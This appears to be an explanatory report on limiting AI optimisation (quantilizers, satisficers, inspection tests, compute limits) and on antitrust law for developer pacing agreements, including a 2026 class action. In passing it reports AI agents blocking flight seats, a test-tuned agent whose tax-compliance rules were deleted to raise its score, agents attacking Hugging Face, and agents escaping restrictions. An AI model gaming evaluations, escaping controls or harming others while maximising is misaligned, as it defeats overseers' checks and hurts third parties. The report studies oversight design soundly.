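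A quantilizer's guarantee also requires that the unmeasured effects be harms, or at least have limited benefits. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, proves that if these effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only plain imitation of the base distribution comes with a guarantee. People's actions may look acceptable on average because large benefits offset large harms, and a quantilizer might keep the harms and drop the benefits.

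### What a quantilizer costs

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects both satisficers and quantilizers to perform significantly worse because they restrict planning everywhere, including on tasks where harder search would be harmless. It does not expect such designs to be worth using.

How much value a quantilizer gives up depends on how the value of actions is distributed. If values follow a normal distribution, an agent that samples from the top 10 per cent scores on average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, rising to 2.67 for the top 1 per cent and 3.37 for the top 0.1 per cent. Each tenfold narrowing adds less to the score than the last but raises the bound on harm tenfold. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) includes a proof that, for normally distributed values, the best of N samples gains at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations, or about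 5.3 for a million samples. A quantilizer that samples from the top 1 per cent therefore gets at least half the gain from searching a million options.

If one standard deviation is worth a million dollars a year to a firm, it gains at most 2.6 million a year by replacing the quantilizer with the million-option search. With a 20 per cent detection rate, a fine of 13 million would deter it. A race for a single prize looks more like a business where a few rare strategies earn a thousand times more than the rest. In such a business, the values are not normally distributed and the gain from harder search could be far larger.

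The tests so far are small. Carey compared quantilizers with imitation of human players and with systems trained to maximise a faulty proxy, on three simulated tasks. In one task, the proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, so the maximiser leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers beat the maximiser in all three tasks. They clearly beat imitation only in the hopping task, with the strictest quantilizer (the top 1 per cent), and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperformed the baselines is therefore too strong.

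*Adjoint Guidance Flow* (2026), a more recent paper on improving performance, bears indirectly on quantilizers. It reports tests of a robot-control model that draws N candidate actions and carries out the one that a second model, the critic, rates highest. As N rose, the critic's predicted advantage rose steadily while actual success collapsed. Four candidates, the smallest number tried, gave the best results, but even these were poor. Methods that used the same critic only to make small corrections to the model's usual behaviour succeeded. On such tasks, a firm would lose no performance by searching less.

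Developers could also build something close to a quantilizer with ordinary training methods. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) describes fine-tuning language models by scoring each output by its rank among the original model's outputs. One number controls how selective the training is. One setting raises the probability of only the top 5 per cent of outputs, and another of only the top 1 per cent. At the theoretical optimum, no output would become more than about 100 or 1,000 times as likely as before, respectively.

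### Aiming for a range

The aspiration-based policies of Dima and colleagues, which keep expected totals inside a chosen range, restrict the result instead of the choice of actions.

Suppose a theatre uses an agent to sell tickets over two days and wants the total to average 100. The agent first works out which average totals each action makes possible. A newspaper advert would sell 20 or 60 tickets on the first day, with equal probability, and the agent could then sell between 10 and 110 more on the second. Average totals from 50 to 150 are therefore possible, so the agent can choose the advert. Its target is halfway along that range, so after the first day it aims for the midpoint of the remaining range, which is 60 more tickets. The total is then 80 or 120, which averages 100. The general method would also let the agent aim for 80 more tickets after a poor first day and 40 more after a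 good one, making the total exactly 100 each time.

The agent may prefer an action that cannot reach the target. If posters would annoy nobody but sell at most 80 tickets, the agent has to balance them with an action that overshoots, such as a mass mailing that sells at least 130. Choosing posters with 60 per cent probability and the mailing with 40 per cent gives an average of 100, which meets the target, but the agent then sometimes sends the mailing it was trying to avoid.

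Where several actions fit, the agent can favour those close to a default policy learned from people. It can also avoid situations where it could make the world very unpredictable, through a fault or on purpose. Dima and colleagues advise against maximising these safety scores as well, and instead use them as weights when choosing an action at random.

The theatre sets the target, so it decides how much performance to give up. But to find the range of achievable sales, an agent with a single measure has to compute the policies that sell the most and the fewest tickets. The satisficer therefore already contains a maximiser, which the owner can activate by raising the target to the top of the range, so an inspector has to monitor the target as well as the software.

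Dima and colleagues tested their planning method on randomly generated decision trees with two actions at each step. The number of rounds of calculation it needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of measured quantities. The method requires a complete model of the environment, and no company has such a model of its market. However, early experiments suggest that an agent with one measure can learn what it needs by trial and error. None of these results show how a large language model would behave under such a target.

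According to Google DeepMind's researchers, developers had not tested most forms of limited optimisation in frontier systems by 2025. They name one exception, a training method that rewards each step according to an overseer's approval and ignores later results. In experiments, this method prevented language-model agents from learning cheats that earn reward only after several steps.

### Whether a non-maximising agent is a coherent idea

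Some critics think the idea of a bounded system is confused. By a well-known theorem, if an agent's preferences are not circular, so that nobody can trade with it repeatedly and leave it with less each time, its choices can be described as maximising some utility function. They conclude that every capable agent must maximise something, and that the only useful question is what it maximises.

Jobst Heitzig's SatisfIA project distinguishes maximisers from other systems by how they arrive at their behaviour, not by whether a function can be fitted to that behaviour afterwards. This makes the distinction coherent, but an inspector who sees only behaviour could not tell a maximiser from a non-maximiser that behaves identically.

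Under the exact definition, a law against maximisers would apply to almost no current AI agent. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) applies Simon's point to these agents, which generally cannot compute the best policy over all possible futures and settle for one that looks adequate. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) still treats approximate maximisers as agents in the usual sense. But if approximate search counts, every system that compares two fares is partly a maximiser, so the law needs a threshold for how much search to allow.

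Heitzig distinguishes optimising from merely improving. Two satisficers that each try to outdo the other need not improve without limit. If the first beats its rival by half a unit, the rival responds with a quarter, and the margins keep halving, the total gain never exceeds one unit. But firms seldom compete through ever-smaller improvements. If each system aims to beat the other's last result by 1 per cent, the result is 2.7 times as high after 100 rounds and can keep rising without limit. Two satisficers can therefore be unbounded as a pair if each one's target depends on the other's performance.

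Other critics accept the distinction but doubt that it matters. They argue that a highly capable system with the wrong goal is dangerous whether or not it maximises, because power and resources help with modest goals too. *The Veto Variable* (2026) says that broad classes of agents tend to keep their options open, but the evidence it cites is uneven: a proof for optimal policies, an argument for learned goals, and measurement only in small simulated worlds. A system with a better route to its goal might still seek power. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that a system able to take many actions in a short time could do both, much as people drink water to stay alive and also look after their health.

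Heitzig agrees that mismatched goals and concentrated power are dangers in their own right, but he has yet to see a formal argument that non-maximisers would seek power as readily as maximisers. His designs also aim for a chance of success well below 100 per cent, so the agent has no reason to gather power to keep raising that chance. It would still have reason to gather power for a task so hard that even a 90 per cent chance of success requires great resources. The critics' argument seems strongest for such tasks, and much weaker for simple ones such as booking a flight.

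### What an inspector could examine

Any test makes two kinds of error, and both change the size of the fine. Let h be the probability that the test flags a maximiser and f the probability that it flags a satisficer by mistake. A firm that maximises gains up to G and pays hF on average, while a satisficing firm pays fF. Satisficing is dominant only if (h − f)F > G, or

F > G/(h − f).

If the test flags both kinds of system equally often, no fine deters anyone. The table uses the booking agencies example, where G is 3 and a satisficer among satisficers earns 6. The error rates are invented, but the reasons for their pattern are given below.

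| What the inspector examines | Maximisers flagged | Satisficers flagged | Fine must exceed | Average fines for a satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training objective | 95% | 90% | 60 | 54 |
| Behaviour in a test, one attempt | 70% | 10% | 5 | 0.5 |
| Behaviour in a test, best of five private attempts | 17% | almost none | 18 | almost none |
| Effects in use | 40% | 5% | 8.6 | 0.4 |

The training objective is the easiest of these to inspect, because it is written down. But nearly all machine learning maximises or minimises something, so a ban on maximising in training would flag almost every system. *Misalignment or misuse?* explains that the reward in training adjusts the system's parameters, which doesn't mean the trained system has reward as its goal. A satisficing agency wrongly flagged by such a ban would lose nine times its profit at the fine in the table's first row.

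Inspecting the training objective misses systems that become maximisers only in use. For example, a developer may train a model only to predict text, and a deployer may then have it write a thousand sales plans and carry out the one with the highest forecast sales.

Behaviour in tests is more direct evidence of whether a system is bounded, provided the test can distinguish maximising from other faults. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose asked models to keep quantities near a target, and designed the rewards so that the best-scoring action was always the desired one. Any failure is therefore clearly the model's own, but a competent maximiser of those rewards would hold the quantity at its target and pass. A test for maximising would have to offer the system extra reward for going past the point where its instructions tell it to stop.

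Pihlakas and Kuriakose also found the failures by reading step-by-step logs, because the averages did not show them. If a system runs out of control in 5 per cent of trials, a test of ten trials like theirs will miss the fault 60 per cent of the time. An inspector would need 59 trials for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Even then, results can depend on the wording of the prompt or on test material that leaked into the training data, two of the problems *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reviews.

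Once a fine depends on a test, developers will work to pass it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automated process that used a faulty evaluator to improve an AI agent's instructions. Because of a labelling error, the agent's correct warnings about missing tax clauses counted as mistakes. The process then deleted the rules on tax compliance, which raised the agent's score but made it worse at its job. A developer could do something similar without bad intent, by adjusting a system until it passes. If a maximiser has a 30 per cent chance of passing a test once, and the developer can try five versions in private and submit the best, the chance of passing rises to 83 per cent. This is why the fine in the third row of the table has to be more than three times as large as the fine in the second. An evaluator stationed inside the company could count the attempts.

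Inspecting a system's effects in use avoids the need to determine what goes on inside it, and also covers any maximising helper. *An Unethical Optimization Principle* (Beale, Battey and colleagues, 2019) shows that, under mild conditions, a system that maximises risk-adjusted returns is disproportionately likely to choose an unethical strategy, even if such strategies are rare, unless its objective allows sufficiently for that risk. If a system takes normally rare, harmful actions unusually often, that is therefore some evidence of hard optimisation.

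The quantilizer's bound would turn this into a test. Suppose human travel agents block seats on dozens of flights for one booking in a thousand, and a firm's AI agent does so for one in two. The AI agent does this 500 times as often as people do, so it cannot be a top-1-per-cent quantilizer of human behaviour, which could do it at most 100 times as often. The inspector can establish this from booking records alone. However, the agent could also fail the test by checking visa rules 500 times as often as people do, which harms nobody. To avoid such false alarms, the inspector has to decide which unusual actions are harmful, and is then enforcing a rule against harm rather than against maximising.

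This kind of evidence is also available only after the system is in use. A delay of some months is tolerable for blocked seats, but the first clear effect of a system that could cause a catastrophe might be the catastrophe itself. Inspecting effects can therefore only supplement an earlier check.

### Limiting resources instead

A regulator could limit the resources a system may use, which would avoid the need to define maximising. Google DeepMind researchers describe such a design, called bounded autonomy, in which a system carries out well-defined tasks with a clearly limited set of resources. They accept that this adds some overhead because people must issue the commands, but think it loses little value because most of the tasks people want help with rarely need full autonomy. They judge satisficers and quantilizers much less favourably.

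Limiting a maximiser's resources also limits how strongly it can optimise. If a system draws N candidates from its base distribution and takes the best, no action can become more than N times as likely as it was under that distribution. A quantilizer with q = 1/N gives the same guarantee. In the example with three answers, the average true value is 0.84 for the best of four candidates and 0.81 for the best of ten. With a hundred candidates, the hack turns up 87 per cent of the time and the average true value falls to 0.47. An inspector can count candidates without a theory of the system's goals.

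A system that reasons at length can compare thousands of options while preparing a single answer, so counting candidates is not enough. The limit would have to cover total computation, running time, money and access to outside accounts, and apply to all of a firm's agents combined. Separate limits on each agent might not have flagged any of those that attacked Hugging Face together.

Some harmless work, such as screening millions of molecules for a new drug, needs enormous resources, so a fixed limit would also produce false alarms. A firm could apply for a higher limit for a stated task, but the regulator would then have to judge the task. If booking agencies gain 3 by exceeding their limit, and meters catch 90 per cent of those that exceed it and wrongly flag 2 per cent of those that do not, a fine above 3.4 would deter them. Their systems could still maximise within the limit. That is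 tolerable for a booking agent with a small limit, but a system that can do great damage with few resources would pass the same inspection.

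## Cartel law and agreements between developers to hold back

Developers could limit their own systems without waiting for a government to set fines or send inspectors. In a pacing agreement, competing developers promise each other to slow or pause developing more capable systems. They could also promise not to build unbounded maximisers. Like the booking agencies, they may all earn more under such a promise if breaking it costs enough. The obstacle is competition law (antitrust law in the United States), which forbids many agreements in which rivals jointly limit what they offer.

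### Why holding back together resembles a cartel

The earlier market with two firms selling the same product shows the resemblance. Acting separately, each firm sells 20 units at 40 dollars and earns 400 dollars. If they agree to sell 15 units each, the price rises to 50 dollars and each earns 450. Customers pay 800 dollars less in total than they would be willing to pay before the agreement, and 450 less after it. They therefore lose 350 dollars, while the two firms together gain 100.

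Each member of this cartel has a reason to cheat. If one firm keeps to 15 units, the other can sell 22 and earn 506 dollars, leaving the first with 345. The economist George Stigler argued in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) that a cartel holds only as well as its members can detect cheating. A pacing agreement has the same weakness, so its members also need ways to watch and punish each other.

The main difference is who else is affected. When both booking agencies give up their maximisers, they spare other travellers 8 units of harm. But the earlier table leaves out the agencies' own clients, who may pay more because the agents no longer search as hard. American courts judge an agreement mainly by its effect on competition and on the buyers in the market, and the travellers who find flights falsely full don't buy from either agency.

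A pacing agreement can also benefit its members in ways unrelated to safety. Developers that train new models less often spend less on chips and electricity, and if all slow down together, none loses customers to the others. An enforcer who sees only the agreement may struggle to tell a sincere safety effort from an ordinary cartel.

### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890), the main US statute on cartels, prohibits every "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains trade to some degree, so courts apply the section only to unreasonable restraints.

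A plaintiff must first prove an agreement. A developer that decides on its own to pause does not violate section 1, even if its rivals then do the same for their own reasons. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that telephone companies' similar conduct was not enough to support a claim without facts that suggested an agreement, because each company might have acted alone.

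Courts then use one of two tests. Under the per se rule, they condemn certain agreements, such as price fixing, without hearing a justification, because they almost always harm competition. Agreements between rivals to limit output usually fall into this group. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. The plaintiff must first show substantial harm to competition. The defendants must then show a benefit to competition, and if they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefit.

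The choice of legal test often decides the case, and the form of an agreement does not always determine which test applies. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), universities had limited the number of college football games on television, an agreement on output and price. The Supreme Court still applied the rule of reason, because a sports league cannot exist unless its members agree on some things, but the universities lost. Developers might also have their pause judged under the rule of reason if it were a necessary part of a joint project, such as a shared investigation of a dangerous capability. It is harder to see what product depends on a general slowdown.

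Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can recover treble damages, which are three times their actual loss. Each member of a conspiracy is liable for the whole sum and cannot make the other members contribute. The Justice Department can also bring criminal charges for the clearest violations, with fines of up to 100 million dollars for a company and up to ten years in prison for an individual.

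### A safety defence that failed

*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is the decision most often cited against a safety defence. The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer, so clients could not compare prices. The society argued that price competition would lead to hasty, inferior work and make buildings and bridges dangerous.

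The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It held that Congress had already chosen competition, and that under the rule of reason a court may consider only how an agreement affects competition. It therefore did not decide whether price competition made bridges less safe. The Court also refused to make an exception for dangerous products. Cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all do serious harm if badly made, so such an exception would amount to repealing the statute.

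The decision leaves some room for safety work. The Court accepted that professional rules may promote competition, and a rule against deceptive bids would be an example. Buyers of AI systems can seldom judge for themselves whether a system stays within its bounds. If developers set up a common test and published the results, buyers could compare systems on safety as well as price, and a court could weigh that as a benefit to competition. An agreement that all developers must slow down because competing is dangerous would rest on the same argument the engineers lost with.

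Felstead (2026), a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, suggests in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court might be more lenient towards AI developers because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who are not party to any transaction, but does not rely on this argument. People who drive over a badly designed bridge have no contract with the engineer either, and that did not help the engineers' society. The argument would have to rest on the size and irreversibility of the harm.

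A promise to exclude one kind of design may be more likely to survive an antitrust challenge than a promise to slow down, because it resembles a product standard. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court described a product standard as "implicitly an agreement not to manufacture, distribute, or purchase certain types of products". Courts nevertheless judge safety standards under the rule of reason if they rest on expert judgement and a fair procedure. A standard against unbounded maximisers might qualify if someone could define precisely which systems it excluded. A vague definition would let members evade the standard and make it look like a cover for something else.

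### A pausing scheme in four versions

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed the most developed scheme of this kind in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Under their scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. The developers then investigate the capability and add precautions, and they resume work when the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

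In the mildest version, each developer decides for itself whether to pause, and only public pressure makes it keep any promise to do so. This carries little legal risk because the developers have made no agreement with each other. It also changes their payoffs little, unless bad publicity is very damaging.

A stronger version is a contract between the developers that specifies what triggers a pause, who checks that everyone has stopped and what the penalty is for cheating. Such a contract could change each developer's best choice, but it is also the version most likely to fall under the per se rule. Felstead points out that the commitment, notification, verification and sanctions that make a pause work would also prove the existence and terms of an agreement. Price-fixing cartels usually hide such evidence, but developers who want to convince each other and the public have to publish it.

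Alaga and Schuett also describe a version with a common auditor, who tests every developer's models and tells the developers when to pause. If each developer signs only with the auditor, no contract directly links two rivals. Felstead thinks this version is easier to defend, but one firm's failed test would still restrict another's output. American courts have long been willing to find a conspiracy between rivals who have no direct contract with each other. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter asking for minimum ticket prices, and each copy named all eight recipients. The Supreme Court held that the distributors had conspired, because each joined the plan knowing that it needed the others to take part.

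The last version is a legal requirement to test and pause, in which the developers need no agreement at all.

Illegality weakens a private agreement in two ways. Suppose the two booking agencies sign a contract with an expected penalty of 4 for using a maximiser, which is enough to deter both. If the agreement is unlawful, a court will generally refuse to collect that penalty, and each agency then gains by breaking its promise, as if it had never signed. If the agencies find another way to collect the penalty, such as leaving deposits with the auditor, they could still be sued for damages. Signing raises each agency's profit by 3, so an agency that expects lawsuits to cost it more than 3 does better not to sign.

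Enforcers can also exploit each member's temptation to cheat. Under the Justice Department's leniency programme, the first member to report a cartel can escape criminal prosecution. A member that wants to leave a secret pacing agreement could report it, avoid prosecution and resume the race while the others dealt with the authorities. Making the agreement public reduces this risk but gives private plaintiffs evidence for a lawsuit.

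In its charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level general AI before OpenAI does. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) argues that the promise to stop competing would probably be lawful on its own, because it is one firm's decision. Assisting the other project requires its consent, so carrying out the whole clause might create an agreement to restrict output. The charter is so vague about when the clause applies that this may never matter.

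### From a conditional offer to a class action

The question became practical in 2026. In an essay reported in June, the Anthropic Institute said Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The Institute thought several well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions.

*Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' account that executives of the three companies signed a joint statement in July, which said that each company faced "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs also said that company representatives had met regularly in a working group since July.

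On 12 September, Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposes three steps. Developers would first let independent evaluators work inside their companies. They would then coordinate on the pace of progress across the industry, and finally governments would cooperate worldwide. The first step requires no agreement between rivals, and Anthropic committed to it regardless of what other developers did.

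The second step raises the antitrust problem, as Amodei recognised. He wrote that the US government should mediate the discussions between companies or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, replied within about an hour that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and committed his company to the first step, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed the essay.

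Altman said two days later that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, confirmed that the company had already worked with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, which made a federal exemption look unlikely.

On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, is a proposed class action on behalf of all paying subscribers in the country. The four claim a single violation of section 1 and ask for treble damages and an order to end the alleged agreement. They argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal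 deal*). This is very close to the reasoning of *Professional Engineers*.

### How strong the subscribers' case is

The complaint cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs rely on press reports and the executives' public statements. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. They also use the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence of intent. If courts accept this reasoning, a company that openly raises a legal doubt will be worse off than one that keeps quiet.

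The plaintiffs do not dispute that the safety concerns are sincere. They do not need to, because under *Professional Engineers* a sincere belief that competition is dangerous is no defence.

It is less clear what any agreement would require the companies to do. Altman committed OpenAI to embedded evaluators, which do not in themselves slow anything, and Musk's three words contain no commitment. None of the quoted replies sets a rate of progress, a date or a limit on training. But *Interstate Circuit* did not require a formal promise, and meetings over several weeks may have produced more definite terms than the public statements. The public evidence looks weakest against SpaceXAI, since the July statement and the talks that Lehane confirmed involved only the other three companies.

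The plaintiffs will also have difficulty showing harm. They have seen no price rise, but they argue that subscribers pay partly for steady improvements, so the same monthly fee buys less if the companies slow down together. Levine reports that the plaintiffs call this a quality-adjusted overcharge and concede that no effect has yet appeared in the companies' products, because development takes months.

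The damages could still be large. Suppose an agreement makes a subscription worth 2 dollars a month less to each of 10 million subscribers for a year. They lose 240 million dollars, which trebles to 720 million. If the plaintiffs have a one-in-four chance of winning, the expected damages are 180 million dollars, and any one defendant might have to pay the whole award. The more effectively an agreement slows improvement, the larger the expected damages.

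To calculate any loss, a court would need to know how fast the models would have improved without the agreement. OpenAI had its own reasons to pause in August and September, when its agents had escaped their restrictions. A delay for such reasons would reduce the value of a subscription without violating section 1.

By mid-November the court had ruled on procedure, but reports of the case mention no decision on the merits. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and to invoke arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides a dispute instead of a court. The subscribers opposed this on 27 October, according to *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026). On 16 November, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that the judge had refused the separation. The court had earlier set the first case conference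 for 23 December 2026.

### Whether developers need protection

Supporters of a safe harbour, meaning conditions under which cooperation is certain to be lawful, argue that legal uncertainty alone deters useful work. A company's lawyers may advise against a joint project that would probably survive in court, because years of litigation would be costly even if the company won. Felstead gives a possible example from 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety problems but used only publicly available models, perhaps because work on unreleased ones seemed legally riskier. A wish to protect trade secrets would explain the choice equally well.

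Others think existing law already permits the safety work that matters. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room to coordinate than people arguing about a waiver suggest, because several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight. Some of the unnamed antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) take a similar view. The Chamber, a business lobby, asked them in November whether agreements to slow the release of new capabilities needed special protection. One suggested that an ordinary standard-setting body could handle safety. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies.

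These views often concern different activities, so they conflict less than they seem to. Sharing accident reports, comparing test methods and agreeing on how to describe a dangerous capability need little protection, because they leave each developer free to build what it likes. But a joint pause restricts what developers build, and supporters of existing law have less to offer on this. One of the Chamber's experts doubted that agencies or courts could weigh safety against lost competition at all, and thought *Professional Engineers* might forbid it. The expert feared that accepting safety as an excuse would encourage people to offer other social aims as excuses.

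A harsher criticism is that the companies want protection from competition and use safety as a pretext. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, has also questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both more safety regulation and exemptions that would let them agree on limits (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

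The leading companies have a commercial lead to protect. In the Tom's Hardware article *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, says that many of the safety concerns are genuine but that the companies are vulnerable to cheaper rivals. The article cites a Mozilla estimate that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were a little over four months behind the leading closed American models. Many of the open-weight models come from China.

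The critics have a good precedent in *Allied Tube*, a case about safety standards. Makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, feared competition from plastic. When a fire-safety association was about to approve plastic conduit, the steel makers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it, and the proposal failed by four votes. Plastic conduit did raise real questions about fumes in a fire, so the commercial motive and the safety argument could coexist.

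A private pause is nevertheless a poor way to keep rivals out. If the three largest developers stop for six months and nobody else does, developers four months behind them catch up. The pause excludes rivals only if a law or an access rule binds them too, for example by requiring tests that a small firm can't afford. Ferguson's suspicion is strongest where companies ask for a pause and such a rule together. A private pause on its own appeals to the companies for a different reason: they can all save money without losing ground to each other. An outside check on whether the time and money went into safety work would at least make that motive harder to hide.

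### Routes through American law

Developers can lawfully campaign together for a rule that requires them to hold back. Since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court has treated joint appeals to government as outside the Sherman Act, even when the result would harm rivals. The subscribers in *Buist* accept that companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption, but they object to developers agreeing to hold back before either exists.

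The other routes vary in who has to act and in how much they protect.

| Route | Who has to act | Effect on a joint pause | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| New agency guidelines | Justice Department and FTC | Could favour the rule of reason | Private and state lawsuits |
| Business review letter | Developers apply, the Justice Department answers | Could approve one described plan | Private and state lawsuits |
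| Wider research-venture statute | Congress | Could guarantee the rule of reason and single damages | A court may still find the pause unlawful |
| Exemption for sharing information | Congress | Protects warnings, but not a promise to stop | Any agreement to limit development |
| Statutory duty to pause | Congress | Requires it | Agreements that go beyond the duty |

The quickest routes need no new statute. In 2000 the Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors, with "safety zones" for projects unlikely to do harm. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 as out of date. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, voted against the withdrawal, so his doubts about an exemption do not mean he opposes guidance. The agencies opened a joint inquiry in 2026. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described them as still revising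 the guidelines. In November, most of the Chamber's experts were still asking for guidance on AI.

The head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division left in February 2026. President Trump nominated Adam Candeub to the post on 21 July, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). The change may affect how the department handles its part of the process, but it is weak evidence of the department's position on pacing agreements.

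A business review letter would give developers a more specific answer. They would describe a plan, and the Justice Department would say whether it currently intended to challenge the plan. The procedure can be slow, but in March 2020 the agencies promised to answer requests related to Covid-19 within seven days of receiving the necessary information, and they could make a similar promise for AI. Neither a letter nor guidelines can stop subscribers or a state's attorney general from suing, so a letter would not have prevented the lawsuit in *Buist*, although a court might take the department's view into account.

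The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which dates from 1984, already gives joint research some protection. Courts judge qualifying ventures by the rule of reason, and members that notify the agencies of a venture are liable only for actual damages. In the example with invented subscribers, the companies' maximum liability would fall from $720 million to $240 million. A joint laboratory for testing models would probably qualify.

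The statute would not cover a pacing agreement, because it excludes agreements that restrict output and generally excludes those that limit what members may research outside the venture. Felstead proposes that Congress extend it to cover limits demonstrably linked to a safety risk, under a process that is open, temporary and subject to review. Even then, the companies would have to show some benefit to competition. Unless the amendment required courts to count safety as such a benefit, *Professional Engineers* would still prevent the companies from using safety to justify the agreement.

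The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further, but for a narrower activity. Companies do not violate antitrust law by sharing warnings of cyber threats, or ways to defend against them, for cybersecurity purposes. A similar exemption for AI could cover warnings about dangerous capabilities, failed tests and near misses. It would help with the step in Alaga and Schuett's scheme in which a developer notifies the others. Each developer would still decide for itself whether to stop, and some might speed up on learning that a competitor is in difficulty.

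The Defense Production Act offers an older route for emergencies. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors, and gives participants who keep to the terms a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate suppliers of protective equipment. The president must first find a threat to national defence, and the attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the same purpose. Trump has described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy", so his administration is unlikely to make either finding.

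A statutory duty would remove this problem. If Congress required every developer to stop work on a model that crossed a given threshold, each would stop because of the statute, and section 1 applies only to agreements. In *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), the Supreme Court upheld a city's rent ceilings for the same reason, because the city, not a conspiracy among landlords, had imposed them. Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term.

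A legal duty to hold back binds even developers that would have refused to sign an agreement, and courts can enforce the penalty for breaking it, so it changes developers' incentives more reliably than a private agreement does. But it requires Congress to decide when a system is too dangerous to develop. Under an agreement, the companies would decide this themselves and could revise their decision as they learned more.

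### European law and the car makers

European Union law applies to agreements that affect trade between member states, wherever the companies have their headquarters. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union expressly covers agreements that limit "technical development". Such agreements are automatically void unless they meet the conditions for an exception, so a European court could not enforce an agreed penalty against a developer that broke one. The European Commission can also fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover for taking part in a prohibited agreement.

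The Commission applied this to technology in July 2021. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, had held regular technical meetings about diesel cars, where they discussed AdBlue, a liquid that removes nitrogen oxides from exhaust fumes. A larger tank lets a car use more AdBlue between refills and so clean its exhaust more thoroughly. Between 2009 and 2014 the companies agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel on one tank of AdBlue. They also assured each other that none would clean exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so.

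The Commission fined Volkswagen about 502 million euros and BMW about 373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about 727 million because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission reduced the fines partly because it had never before based a cartel decision on technical development alone, without any agreement on prices or on dividing up markets. The US Justice Department had settled a similar case, brought in 1969, against car makers it accused of jointly delaying pollution controls.

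Like the car makers' agreement, a pacing agreement would have rivals promise not to offer the best technology they can build. But the car makers held back a technology that would have protected other people, while developers would hold back one that might endanger them. The Commission told the car makers which parts of their cooperation were lawful, including a standard filler neck for the tank and common quality standards for the liquid. By analogy, developers could probably share test methods and safety techniques, but should not agree to limit safety to what the law requires.

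If an agreement meets four conditions, Article 101(3) allows it even though it would otherwise be unlawful. The agreement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress, and consumers must receive a fair share of the benefit. Its restrictions must be indispensable to that benefit, and it must not eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

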